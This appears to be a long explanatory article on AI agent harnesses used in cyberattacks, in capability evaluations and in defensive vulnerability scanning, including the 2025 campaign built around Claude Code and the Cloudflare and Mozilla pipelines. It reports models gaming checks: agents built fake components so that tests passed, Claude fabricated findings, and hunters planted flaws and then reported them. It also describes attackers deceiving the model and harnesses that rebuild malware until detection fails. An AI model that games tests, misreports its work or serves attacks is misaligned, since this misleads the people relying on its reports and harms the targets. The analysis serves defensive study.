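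Blocking the network does not solve the whole problem. Dan and colleagues found that some agents, unable to download a missing software component, built a fake one that let their repair pass the tests. The fake components were not part of the submitted repairs, so the researchers began testing each repair on a fresh copy of the system. They did not do this in their comparison of three harnesses, where they graded each run in the same container the agent had used. A model may also have memorised published solutions during training, which no network rule can prevent.

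In cyber tests, blocking all internet access may make an agent seem weaker than it would be in practice, because a real attacker can read software manuals and public descriptions of vulnerabilities. It is probably better to withhold the answers to the particular task and give the agent a local copy of ordinary reference material.

### Estimating the most a model can do

A company choosing a product needs the score of the system it will use. A safety evaluator usually needs to know whether anyone could get dangerous performance out of the model, so the best score across harnesses matters more than the average. In the two-by-two example, model A averages 47.5, but the relevant figure is at least 55, because the model reached 55 with one harness and somebody may later build a better one.

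A poor harness can make an agent appear safe by causing it to fail. In joint work on agents that handle sensitive data, Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart note that an agent that fails to carry out its task may appear safe because it leaks nothing (Singapore AISI, 2026). They therefore recommend measuring capability and safety separately. The same applies to an attacking agent whose tool calls never reach the target.

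An evaluator should try several harnesses, including the developer's own harness for the model and one built for the kind of task. Specialised harnesses won 20 of 24 comparisons in the study by Kapoor and colleagues, and the Incalmo toolkit let models of the time complete attacks that they could not complete without it. The evaluator also has to raise the budget until further increases stop improving results, and to disable refusals where possible, as AISI did for its Zero Energy test.

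Reading the logs matters as much as adding harnesses to the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Such failures are a reason to repair the set-up and run the test again, because an evaluator who leaves them in the results will underestimate the model.

Trying many harnesses and reporting the best score can also cause an overestimate. Suppose seven harnesses all have a true success rate of 50%, and each gets 100 independent attempts. The best of them will score about 57% on average by chance alone. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring it on another avoids this error. When Yao and colleagues did this, choosing a separate harness for each model instead of one for all models raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points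 but made almost no difference to the average score.

A reasonable objection to searching for the best harness is that a good enough harness may do the difficult part itself, as Incalmo partly did. Running a much weaker model in the same harness is a useful check. If the weaker model also succeeds, most of the ability probably comes from the harness. If attackers can get that harness, the danger is still real, but restricting the stronger model would do little to reduce it.

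The cost of these comparisons varies widely. Zhang and colleagues tested nine combinations, with 1,800 attempts in total, for $216. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, testing nine combinations with ten attempts each would cost about $15,000, not including any time spent improving a harness.

An attacker may have months to improve a harness that an evaluator tested for a week. With an open-weight model, the attacker can also retrain the model to suit the harness. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, one new harness proved better only after such training. Evaluators who report a maximum score should therefore state how much effort they put into finding it and allow for further improvement, especially if the success rate was still rising when they stopped.

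## What harnesses do in real intrusions

Evaluators have to guess how good an attacker's harness might become. Investigations of real intrusions show what some attackers have already built, although most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security services.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks for espionage. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which the cybersecurity news outlet SC Media interprets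 as about 10% to 17% of the targets.

### Who did what in the 2025 campaign

The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code, which is itself a harness, so the model ran inside two layers of software, Anthropic's and the attackers'. The attackers' layer gave small technical tasks to Claude sub-agents, recorded progress, moved each attack from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions. It used MCP servers to connect Claude to machines for running commands, a browser, code-analysis tools and a service that checked whether an exploit had worked. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. The attackers also misrepresented their purpose to Claude.

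| Stage | Claude | The attackers' framework | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Started work on several targets at once | Picked the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Explored the target's systems and interpreted the results | Supplied the tools and tracked progress | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw and wrote an exploit | Ran the commands and collected evidence of success | Approved the attack |
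| Moving through the network | Tested stolen credentials and mapped what they opened | Passed new tasks to sub-agents | Authorised use of the credentials |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Combined results from different sessions | Decided what to take |

Anthropic's description does not clearly separate the first two columns. In one passage, Anthropic says the framework used Claude as the orchestrator that broke attacks into tasks. In another, it describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system with its own orchestration logic. If ordinary code did the planning, a weaker model might have been enough for the rest.

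Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter announcement, it adds that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. Anthropic doesn't explain in either document whether the percentage counts tasks, requests or hours. The full report includes times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People account for about 3% to 5% of the total time in these examples, well below the 10% to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to them overall.

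The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which people did. "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework," Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Once they had built it, they could use it against every target. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator.

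Claude also slowed the attackers down by often overstating its findings and sometimes fabricating them. It reported credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. Lasso's attacking agents had the same weakness in tests. The attackers' framework could catch a false claim about an exploit, because its confirmation service relied on a response from the target instead of Claude's report. It had no comparable check on whether a stolen document was valuable, so a person had to judge. Anthropic doesn't say how many false claims Claude made, so it's hard to know how much labour the attackers saved.

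### Disputes over the evidence

Many security researchers objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Reports on intrusions usually include *indicators of compromise*, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which help other organisations look for the same attack, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that organisations could not tell from the report whether they had been victims.

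Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations it has information-sharing agreements with. Graham later testified that these partners included other leading AI labs. Private sharing helps the partners defend themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else verify Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, now has an entry on the campaign, but the entry is based on Anthropic's report and so adds no independent confirmation.

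Critics also questioned how much the AI contributed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa doubts the 90% figure. She calls the operation "a hybrid model" and says existing frameworks and scripts could match its efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thinks the attacks were simple but that AI doing so much of the orchestration was new.

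Scripts could have done the scanning. They are much less suited to writing an exploit for a newly found flaw or sorting an unfamiliar company's data by intelligence value, and Anthropic says Claude did both. Still, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was right that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. To find out, they would need logs from the campaign or a test of the same framework with a weaker model, and Anthropic has published neither.

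The attribution to China is also hard to check. Graham cited the hidden network the attackers used to reach Claude, the choice of targets, and activity that followed the Chinese working day and national holidays. SC Media noted that Anthropic's report did not explain how the company made the attribution and that no government agency had publicly confirmed it at the time. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice, and suggested that the group wanted publicity. Graham's explanation, that the attackers wanted the most capable technology available, requires fewer assumptions.

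Anthropic's announcement contained one clear error. It first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The original figure still circulates, for instance in Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*.

### What changed in 2026

Building the harness was the hardest part of the 2025 operation, but by 2026 attackers could download much of one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the 2025 campaign's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some had built their own frameworks, while others used public ones such as PentAGI, which reproduce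 much of the same software.

The division of labour varied between operations:

| Operation | What the harness did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, a suspected Russian espionage group | Monitored whether security products detected its malware and had agents rebuild it if they did | Made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instruction files |
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | Ran many sub-agents in parallel and saved targets, credentials and progress between sessions | Developed the workflows and took a direct part in intrusions |
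| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor | Sent agents to investigate and attack in parallel, then retested their findings | Set the scope for each target |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking political activist | Managed sub-agents and switched between stolen accounts | Chose political targets and published stolen data |

A reliable check is useful to an attacker because it lets agents keep revising their work without a person to judge each version. In GTG-20006's harness, the check was whether a security product detected the malware. New detection rules used to slow such groups down, but Anthropic warns that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, get around them faster than defenders can write them. The group's members had partly shifted from carrying out attacks to maintaining the instructions that drove them.

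People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack, how to make money and which results to trust. Several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's report came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. Automation mainly reduced the labour per target, which made less valuable targets worth attacking.

The activist GTG-50029 gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked organisations. That is a higher success rate than in the 2025 campaign, but the targets included small political websites as well as software companies, so the difference is weak evidence that the models or harnesses had improved. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, and describes them as not typical of misuse, so they are examples of what attackers can do and can't be used to estimate how often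 they do it.

Stolen access to AI models also became an important resource for attackers. An *API key* is a secret code that lets software send requests to a model, with the usage billed to the key's owner. Attackers who steal one can sell it or run their harness at the owner's expense, and the provider at first sees the activity under the owner's name. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

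Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports a similar shift among attackers, from early AI-enabled operations to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

### An intrusion in under ten hours

Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which one person used several AI agents to break into a company's network. Its report, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describes the intrusion from the victim's side. In less than ten hours, the agents mapped internal systems, found passwords in the company's source code, took over administrator accounts and gained access to its cloud services. Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need around two weeks.

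The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. The harness called several leading models in parallel and passed information between agents in structured text files. The models interpreted each tool's output and chose the next step. The intrusion did not require a previously unknown flaw. The attacker also had an agent leave the victim an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited.

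The estimate of two weeks is a rough judgment by experienced investigators, since nobody gave a human team the same task. The attack took no more than an eighth of that time if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, or about a thirty-fourth if it means calendar time. Unit 42 also compares the scale of the attack to a coordinated effort by several teams but doesn't give their size, so the figures aren't enough to calculate how many hours of labour the attacker saved. As in the 2025 case, the estimate doesn't appear to include the time spent preparing the harness.

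The attacker told Unit 42 during negotiations that the operation had used leading AI models and frameworks designed for attacks. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also observed parallel calls to models, files for passing notes between agents, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. Its account doesn't name the models or the framework, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from either.

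The attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but an ordinary control, rules protecting the main copy of the code, blocked the change. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, said in a separate interview that AI-assisted attacks did not yet call for organisations to redesign their defence strategy.

### What each defender can see

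A company under attack sees what the agent does to its systems, while the model's provider sees the text that produces those actions. Neither normally has the whole picture:

| Observer | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its own model, including tool results, and the model's outputs | Work done with other models or by people elsewhere |
| Target organisation | Scans, logins, commands and files on its own systems | The prompts, the harness's code and often the model's name |
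| Owner of a stolen API key | Unexpected use and charges | The full operation that the key is supporting |

In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic's automated systems flagged suspicious activity, which led to a human investigation. The attackers had spread the work across many accounts, so investigators had to connect tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic could then identify targets and warn them, which a single victim could not have done. But as the model provider, it saw only the attackers' use of Claude. It found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams, whose work may have left no trace on Anthropic's service.

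Lee, of the security training organisation SANS Institute, argues that the opening stages of such attacks happen inside the AI service, where the target's security team cannot see them. That is true of planning and writing exploits, but less true of reconnaissance, because a scan has to reach the target's systems. So the target may have evidence of the attack, but not enough to recognise an AI agent.

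No single piece of evidence can prove that an attacker used a language model, according to Volexity, a security company quoted by the technology news site The Stack. Volexity concluded that one group had used one from a combination of signs, including the pace of its campaigns and decisions that made no sense. Unit 42 recommends looking for structured notes in Markdown, a common text format, as well as bursts of requests, rapid switching between failed and successful logins, and sudden use of AI models by unexpected accounts. The notes alone are weak evidence of an attack, because many companies' own developers use coding agents that leave similar files.

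### Identifying the harness when the model is unknown

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) presents a way for defenders to identify both the model and the harness behind an attack. Defenders cannot question the attacking model directly, so the method relies on the agent's responses to traps on the target system. Patterns in the agent's writing help identify the model. Agents told to conceal their identity gave less reliable model names, but their writing still contained useful clues.

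The method tries to identify the harness by testing how long it lets commands run and how it schedules tool calls. For example, a deliberately slow response could reveal a harness that stops every command after 30 seconds. These traits belong to the harness, so they could remain recognisable after an attacker changes the model. However, an attacker who knows about the test could change the time limit.

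Models can leave patterns in their actions as well. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identified which of 14 models was controlling a web browser with an F1 score of up to 96%. An F1 score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of each model's runs that the method finds. Standardising the agents' system prompts sharply reduced the score, but not when the classifier had trained on agents with several prompt formats. The test assumed the defender knew the visitor was an AI agent, so it didn't test the harder task of distinguishing agents from human visitors.

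Correctly identifying the harness may not identify the attacker. PentAGI is available to anyone, so two intrusions with its traits may have nothing else in common. Custom instructions, file layouts and ways of recording progress are probably better evidence of a link, though attackers can copy those too. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because individuals can now run campaigns that used to require a skilled team. Working hours, which were part of the evidence against China in 2025, are also less informative when agents run on a schedule while their owners are away.

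An attacker can keep the harness and replace the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports on a campaign, analysed by Amazon, in which the attacker used at least two commercial model providers. The attacker Unit 42 described also used several models. Banning an account or otherwise restricting access to one model therefore slows an attacker most when they have no other model that works well in the same harness. Replacing the model isn't always easy, because some models perform badly in certain harnesses. Amazon also found that, even with more than one model, the attacker it studied mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks.

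Providers and targets can fill some of the gaps by sharing what they see. A provider can pass on addresses and target names, and a target can report the time of an attack and the files it left behind. Sharing only helps during an intrusion if it is fast. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, while the intrusion Unit 42 investigated took less than ten hours.

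Unit 42 recommends preparing automatic responses that revoke credentials, end login sessions and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. These responses don't require defenders to identify the model or the harness. They are also suited to defending against attackers that can fail often and keep trying, such as the agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) reports that most of those agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions achieved nothing.

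## How harnesses are used for defensive code review

Defenders searching a private copy of their own code can tolerate many failed attempts. Their problem is coverage, because they want to find as many flaws as possible and an attacker may need only one. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, has published one of the most detailed accounts of a harness built for this purpose. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's repositories, each holding the files of one software project. A month later, *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) described a system that had covered 128 repositories.

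### Why one agent covers little of a large codebase

Cloudflare first pointed a general coding agent at a repository and asked it to find vulnerabilities. The agent always produced findings, but it examined very little of the code. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the attack surface before the context window fills and compaction begins.

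That rough estimate is for investigating code, which takes far more work than reading it. If a line averages ten tokens, 100,000 lines come to about a million tokens, and an agent with a large context window could read most of them once. But a review has to check each part of the program for each type of flaw separately. With 200 parts and 10 types of flaw, that makes 2,000 checks. Each may need several searches and test runs, and a coding agent usually pursues one hypothesis at a time.

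When the request is broad, the model also searches without focus. Cloudflare got better results when it named one type of attack and one function, and gave the model a description of the system and a record of earlier work on that area.

Before building the full harness, Cloudflare used a "skill", a file of about 450 lines of instructions that took an agent through a seven-phase audit in one session. A single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found, and mostly the simpler ones. Its share of all the bugs was probably lower, since several runs could have missed some too. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* also advises running its scanner several times on the same code. If Cloudflare's skill crashed, the audit had to start again, and a session in one repository had no access to the programs that depended on it. Over about six weeks, Cloudflare turned each phase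 into a separate agent and connected the agents through an orchestrator and a database.

### One suspected bug in eight stages

The orchestrator and the database are ordinary code and serve every stage. The table lists any other ordinary code that Cloudflare describes.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Other ordinary code | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recon | A repository | A description of the system, a list of attack types and the first tasks | None described | Agents wander without shared context |
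| Hunt | One attack type and one area | Suspected flaws, each with a test and a draft patch | The sandbox | Agents speculate without running anything |
| Validate | One suspected flaw | A verdict, or a request for manual reproduction | Checks on file paths and formats | Agents approve their own findings |
| Gapfill | Areas with little testing | New hunt tasks | None described | Agents keep returning to attacks that worked before |
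| Dedupe | Overlapping findings | One record per underlying bug | Part of the matching | One bug counts several times |
| Trace | A confirmed flaw in shared code | A judgment on whether outside input can reach it | An index of functions and a map of dependencies | An unreachable flaw passes for a vulnerability |
| Feedback | Failed validations and repeated misses | Improved prompts for waiting tasks | None described | Later tasks repeat earlier mistakes |
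| Report | Findings that survived | A structured report | The whole stage | Findings arrive as prose that software cannot sort |

Suppose this harness scans the upload program from the earlier examples, in which the import page skips the length check on file names from partner sites. During recon, three agents read the project and record how to build it, where outside data enters and which parts trust each other. They start from about ten built-in attack types and can add others specific to the project, such as file names that bypass the cleaning function. One resulting task is to look for memory corruption in the function that saves uploads.

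A hunter takes that task while about fifty others work on theirs. It finds the skipped check, compiles a small piece of the program and crashes it with an overlong name. Cloudflare says that giving hunters a sandbox where they can crash programs improved quality more than any other change. If the hunter also finds something odd in the login code, it can start a sibling agent there and continue with its own task. Sibling agents handle about 9% of tasks overall, though the rate depends heavily on the model.

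When an agent lacks a tool, it adds a request to a wishlist, and the harness reruns the task once a person has supplied the tool. Agents had made 25,472 such requests, about 200 per repository. One was for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm a proof of concept. Cloudflare had also connected Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, but the hunters never used it in a month.

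During validation, ordinary code first checks that the cited files exist and that the test and patch are in a readable format. An isolated agent with a different prompt then tries to disprove the finding, perhaps by looking for a length limit elsewhere on the partner sites' route. This agent cannot file findings of its own. Gapfill might show that the import page still needs testing for other types of attack, and each extra pass costs about half as much as the initial hunt.

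Another hunter may have reported "missing length check on the import page". One fix would close both reports, so the dedupe stage merges them.

Tracing matters if the save function belongs to a library that other programs use, say a public photo service and a backup tool. One tracing agent per program checks whether an attacker's input can reach the function. An attacker can reach the flaw through the photo service, which accepts names from anyone, but not through the backup tool, which generates its own. The tracer then queues new hunts in the photo service's repository. Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage.

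The last two stages changed between Cloudflare's two accounts. In May, the feedback stage turned reachable flaws into new hunts, and an agent wrote the reports. By June, the tracer created those hunts, the feedback stage rewrote the prompts of waiting tasks, and a script, which cannot invent details, produced the reports.

Cloudflare keeps each agent's context below 25% of the window (for example, 50,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window) because it finds that models start to hallucinate as the window fills. Every stage saves its results in the database, so a crash loses only the task in progress. This matters because a scan can take hours, and the longest took just over 14.

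A failed hunt can also look like clean code. Model providers sometimes return an error message as if it were a normal reply, and the orchestrator would then record an empty run as a success. Cloudflare therefore checks the text of replies and reruns any hunt that ends with no findings. The rerun protects against a false all-clear, but it also gives the model another chance to report a nonexistent flaw in clean code, which makes the validator more important.

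### Judging and fixing the finding

The upload bug now enters a separate validation system, which also receives findings from another harness. The validation system runs on a different model from the discovery harness. The earlier measurements of correlated reviewers suggest that this partly protects against shared errors.

The system first checks whether it has already recorded the bug. Comparing every pair among 13,841 findings would take about 96 million comparisons. Ordinary code therefore indexes the files, functions, trust boundaries and rare words in each finding, and an agent compares the new finding only with a short list of likely matches. The output is either a new record or a link to an existing one. If a later scan finds the same bug again, the system uses a stable identifier to reopen the existing record.

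A judging agent then checks the finding against the deployment settings, internal documentation, tickets and latest source code. It returns a risk score and the name of the team that owns the code. If no partner site is currently connected, for example, the upload bug is real but latent. This step keeps engineers from rushing to fix unused code or receiving another team's bug.

The fixing agent receives the draft patch and the test, adapts both to the repository's style and applies the patch. Ordinary code runs the test before and after this change. The result is a branch, a separate copy of the code with the proposed change, which a person must review before it is merged into the main version.

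In Cloudflare's typical timetable for a repository of about 30,000 lines, most of the time passes after the agents have finished. Discovery takes 3 to 4 hours and produces 100 findings, and narrowing them to 80 distinct bugs takes another 3 hours. The fixes take nearly 7 hours at 5 minutes each, bringing the total to about 14 hours. Deploying the roughly ten most urgent fixes then takes 5 days, and deploying the rest takes 15 to 20 days.

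### What the figures count

By June 2026, the two systems had produced these lifetime totals:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery harness | 20,799 |
| Survived its validation | 12,057 |
| Held in the validation system, including another harness's findings | 13,841 |
| Set aside as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as wrong repository, low risk or similar | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

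The 13,841 findings came from 145 repositories and should not be counted as confirmed vulnerabilities. About 39% were duplicates that remained after the discovery harness had merged some. The 7,245 that reached engineers also include configuration errors and bugs that nobody can exploit from the internet. Models made most of these judgments, and the published totals do not show how many findings the engineers accepted or fixed. Cloudflare says the findings came from an isolated research experiment and are not a list of open vulnerabilities in its products.

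The discovery validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare credits to better context from the recon stage. That may be right, but a more lenient validator would also lower the rate. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to check a random sample of both accepted and rejected findings.

Cloudflare does not claim to know what share of bugs it misses. Calculating that would require the total number of real bugs in the code, which nobody knows. Cloudflare instead tracks whether new runs keep finding new bugs, which they do, and how many combinations of area and attack type it has tested, but neither measure shows how many bugs remain.

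The overlap between runs gives at best a rough estimate of the total number of bugs. Suppose runs A and B each find 40 real bugs, and 20 of those are the same. Run B found half of run A's bugs, so if it also found half of all bugs, the total would be 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80. This works only if the runs are independent and all bugs are equally easy to find. In practice, both runs tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Tests on code with known bugs, like Mjolnir's 34, give a missed-bug rate, but only for that set of bugs.

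### Safeguards against false success

Cloudflare reports that an agent will sometimes edit the program so that its exploit works, and then report the flaw it created. Others write a test that proves something trivial, such as that a function for running commands runs commands. Some build a working exploit for an attack that makes no sense.

The first safeguard requires a hunter to specify who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses before filing a finding. The required order of fields in the report enforces this. For the upload bug, the attacker is someone who controls file names on a partner site and can corrupt memory on the company's server. A finding that someone with write permission to a database can write to it fails this requirement, because the attacker gains nothing new.

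Each confirmed finding also needs a proof-of-concept test that runs on the unmodified code. Cloudflare treats a finding without one as fake. This rule makes sense for a queue with thousands of entries, but it can lose real bugs that are hard to demonstrate or for which the model inconsistently refuses to write an exploit. The wishlist and a category for manual reproduction recover some of these bugs.

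The patch then has to change the test's result from fail to pass. The test checks for safe behaviour, so it should fail while the flaw is present:

| Before the patch | After the patch | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects the flaw and the patch removes it |
| Fails | Fails | The patch does not work, or the test is faulty |
| Passes | Passes | The test never detected the flaw |
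| Passes | Fails | The patch broke something that worked |

When a test goes from failing to passing, that is good evidence that the patch fixed one behaviour, but the patch may still break another. Suppose the fixing agent stops the upload crash by cutting every file name to 255 characters. The test now passes, but two long names with the same first 255 characters become identical, and the second upload overwrites the first. Cloudflare saw a few model-written patches go out that fixed the original bug and quietly broke something else.

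The fixing agent usually runs only the affected test, so its check could miss the overwritten files. It runs the full set only when it cannot select a single test. If a wider run detects damage, the system blocks the change. Otherwise the reviewer has to notice it, which is one reason human reviewers have to examine a change before approving it.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, used similar checks without human involvement. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. To score for a discovery, a system had to submit an input that triggered the bug, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes a patching task from the competition, in which the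 system receives a proof of the vulnerability and a set of tests for the program's normal functions. Those functional tests could catch the overwritten uploads if one of them used two long names.

### Mozilla's work on Firefox

Mozilla built a similar harness for a single very large program, its Firefox browser. In early experiments, Mozilla had older models read risky code without running it, which produced too many false reports to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the key improvement as a harness that creates and runs reproducible tests. The engineers built it on top of their existing system for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash.

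Each job ran on its own temporary virtual machine and searched one target file. The rest of the pipeline removed duplicates, tracked and ranked the bugs, and moved fixes into releases. Mozilla found that it had to build this part specifically for Firefox and revise it many times with the engineers who received the bugs. Cloudflare runs one harness without tuning it for each programming language, although the harness's judging agent depends on the company's own records.

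Mozilla's rule on modified code has an exception. Firefox displays web pages in a sandboxed process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to escape from it. When the model looks for such an escape, it may change Firefox's source code as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandboxed process, because the attacker is assumed to control that process already. A proof of concept on modified code can therefore be valid if the changes give the attacker only abilities that are already part of the stated attack.

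Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It attributes 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150, to Mythos Preview. Outsiders reported 41. The other 111 were split roughly equally among further Mythos Preview findings, findings from other models in the same pipeline, and findings from other methods such as fuzzing. In total, the pipeline found about 345 of the bugs, or roughly four-fifths.

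These numbers are stronger evidence than Cloudflare's because they count bugs that engineers fixed. Mozilla also released details of twelve bugs earlier than usual, including one 20-year-old bug, so outsiders can examine them. But it does not report how many candidates it rejected or what the search cost, so nobody can compare the two harnesses' efficiency. Both companies used Mythos Preview and each describes its own work, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

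Even a bug that gets fixed may not have been practical to exploit. Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating mostly on the kind of memory error that a crash reveals, and generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm that the bug could be used in an attack. Skipping that step avoids wrongly dismissing a dangerous bug and leaves more time for repairs. An attacker would usually need to combine several high-severity bugs to take over Firefox.

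The logs also contained useful evidence about failed attacks. The model repeatedly tried a type of sandbox escape that outside researchers had used, and an earlier change to Firefox's design blocked it each time.

### The burden on maintainers

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, often volunteers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

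Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has described what it is like to receive AI vulnerability reports. At first, the problem was fabricated reports, with crashes that never happened and functions that didn't exist. By October 2026, most reports were competent, but this did not reduce the work. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says each issue takes hours to days and notes that better reports take longer to assess. Even at two hours each, Cloudflare's 7,245 findings would take one full-time engineer about eight years to assess.

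A scan of curl with Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's security team spent several hours assessing them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The agents had rechecked each candidate by inspecting the source code in the main session, which is weaker than Cloudflare's separate validation. A validator that compared each finding with curl's documentation might have rejected the three that concerned documented behaviour. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms, and Stenberg considers AI tools much better than traditional code analysers.

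In November, curl received 45 suspected vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service for open-source projects. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed 5 (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs, so 91% of the reports identified a real defect.

The definition of a valid finding matters just as much in larger programmes. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of candidate flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, it listed 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms reviewed the findings that looked serious first, so the rate may not apply to the other 31,590.

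Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the findings to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. That share should rise, because many reports were recent and patches take time. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside firm's review, in some cases because the maintainers asked it to. Anthropic says human triage limits the rate of disclosure, and skipping the outside review moves some of that triage to the maintainers.

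In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, a former lead of the Go programming language's security team, questions whether outside reports still deserve special treatment. He argues that maintainers can now run the same models themselves, so the scarce work is deciding which findings are real. He thinks outsiders can help with that only if the maintainers already trust them. This is persuasive for a report on its own, but a report that includes a test maintainers can run requires less trust.

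Some organisations now filter findings before reporting them to maintainers. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduces MDASH, a harness whose developers include several members of the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of MDASH's raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. That is an average of about 16 per project, which a small team could plausibly handle.

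Stenberg finds that his team can usually fix a problem quickly once they have confirmed it. Delivering the fix to users can take longer, and that delay has become more dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used about $1,000 of computing to produce working attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model succeeded against six recent Firefox releases. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026).

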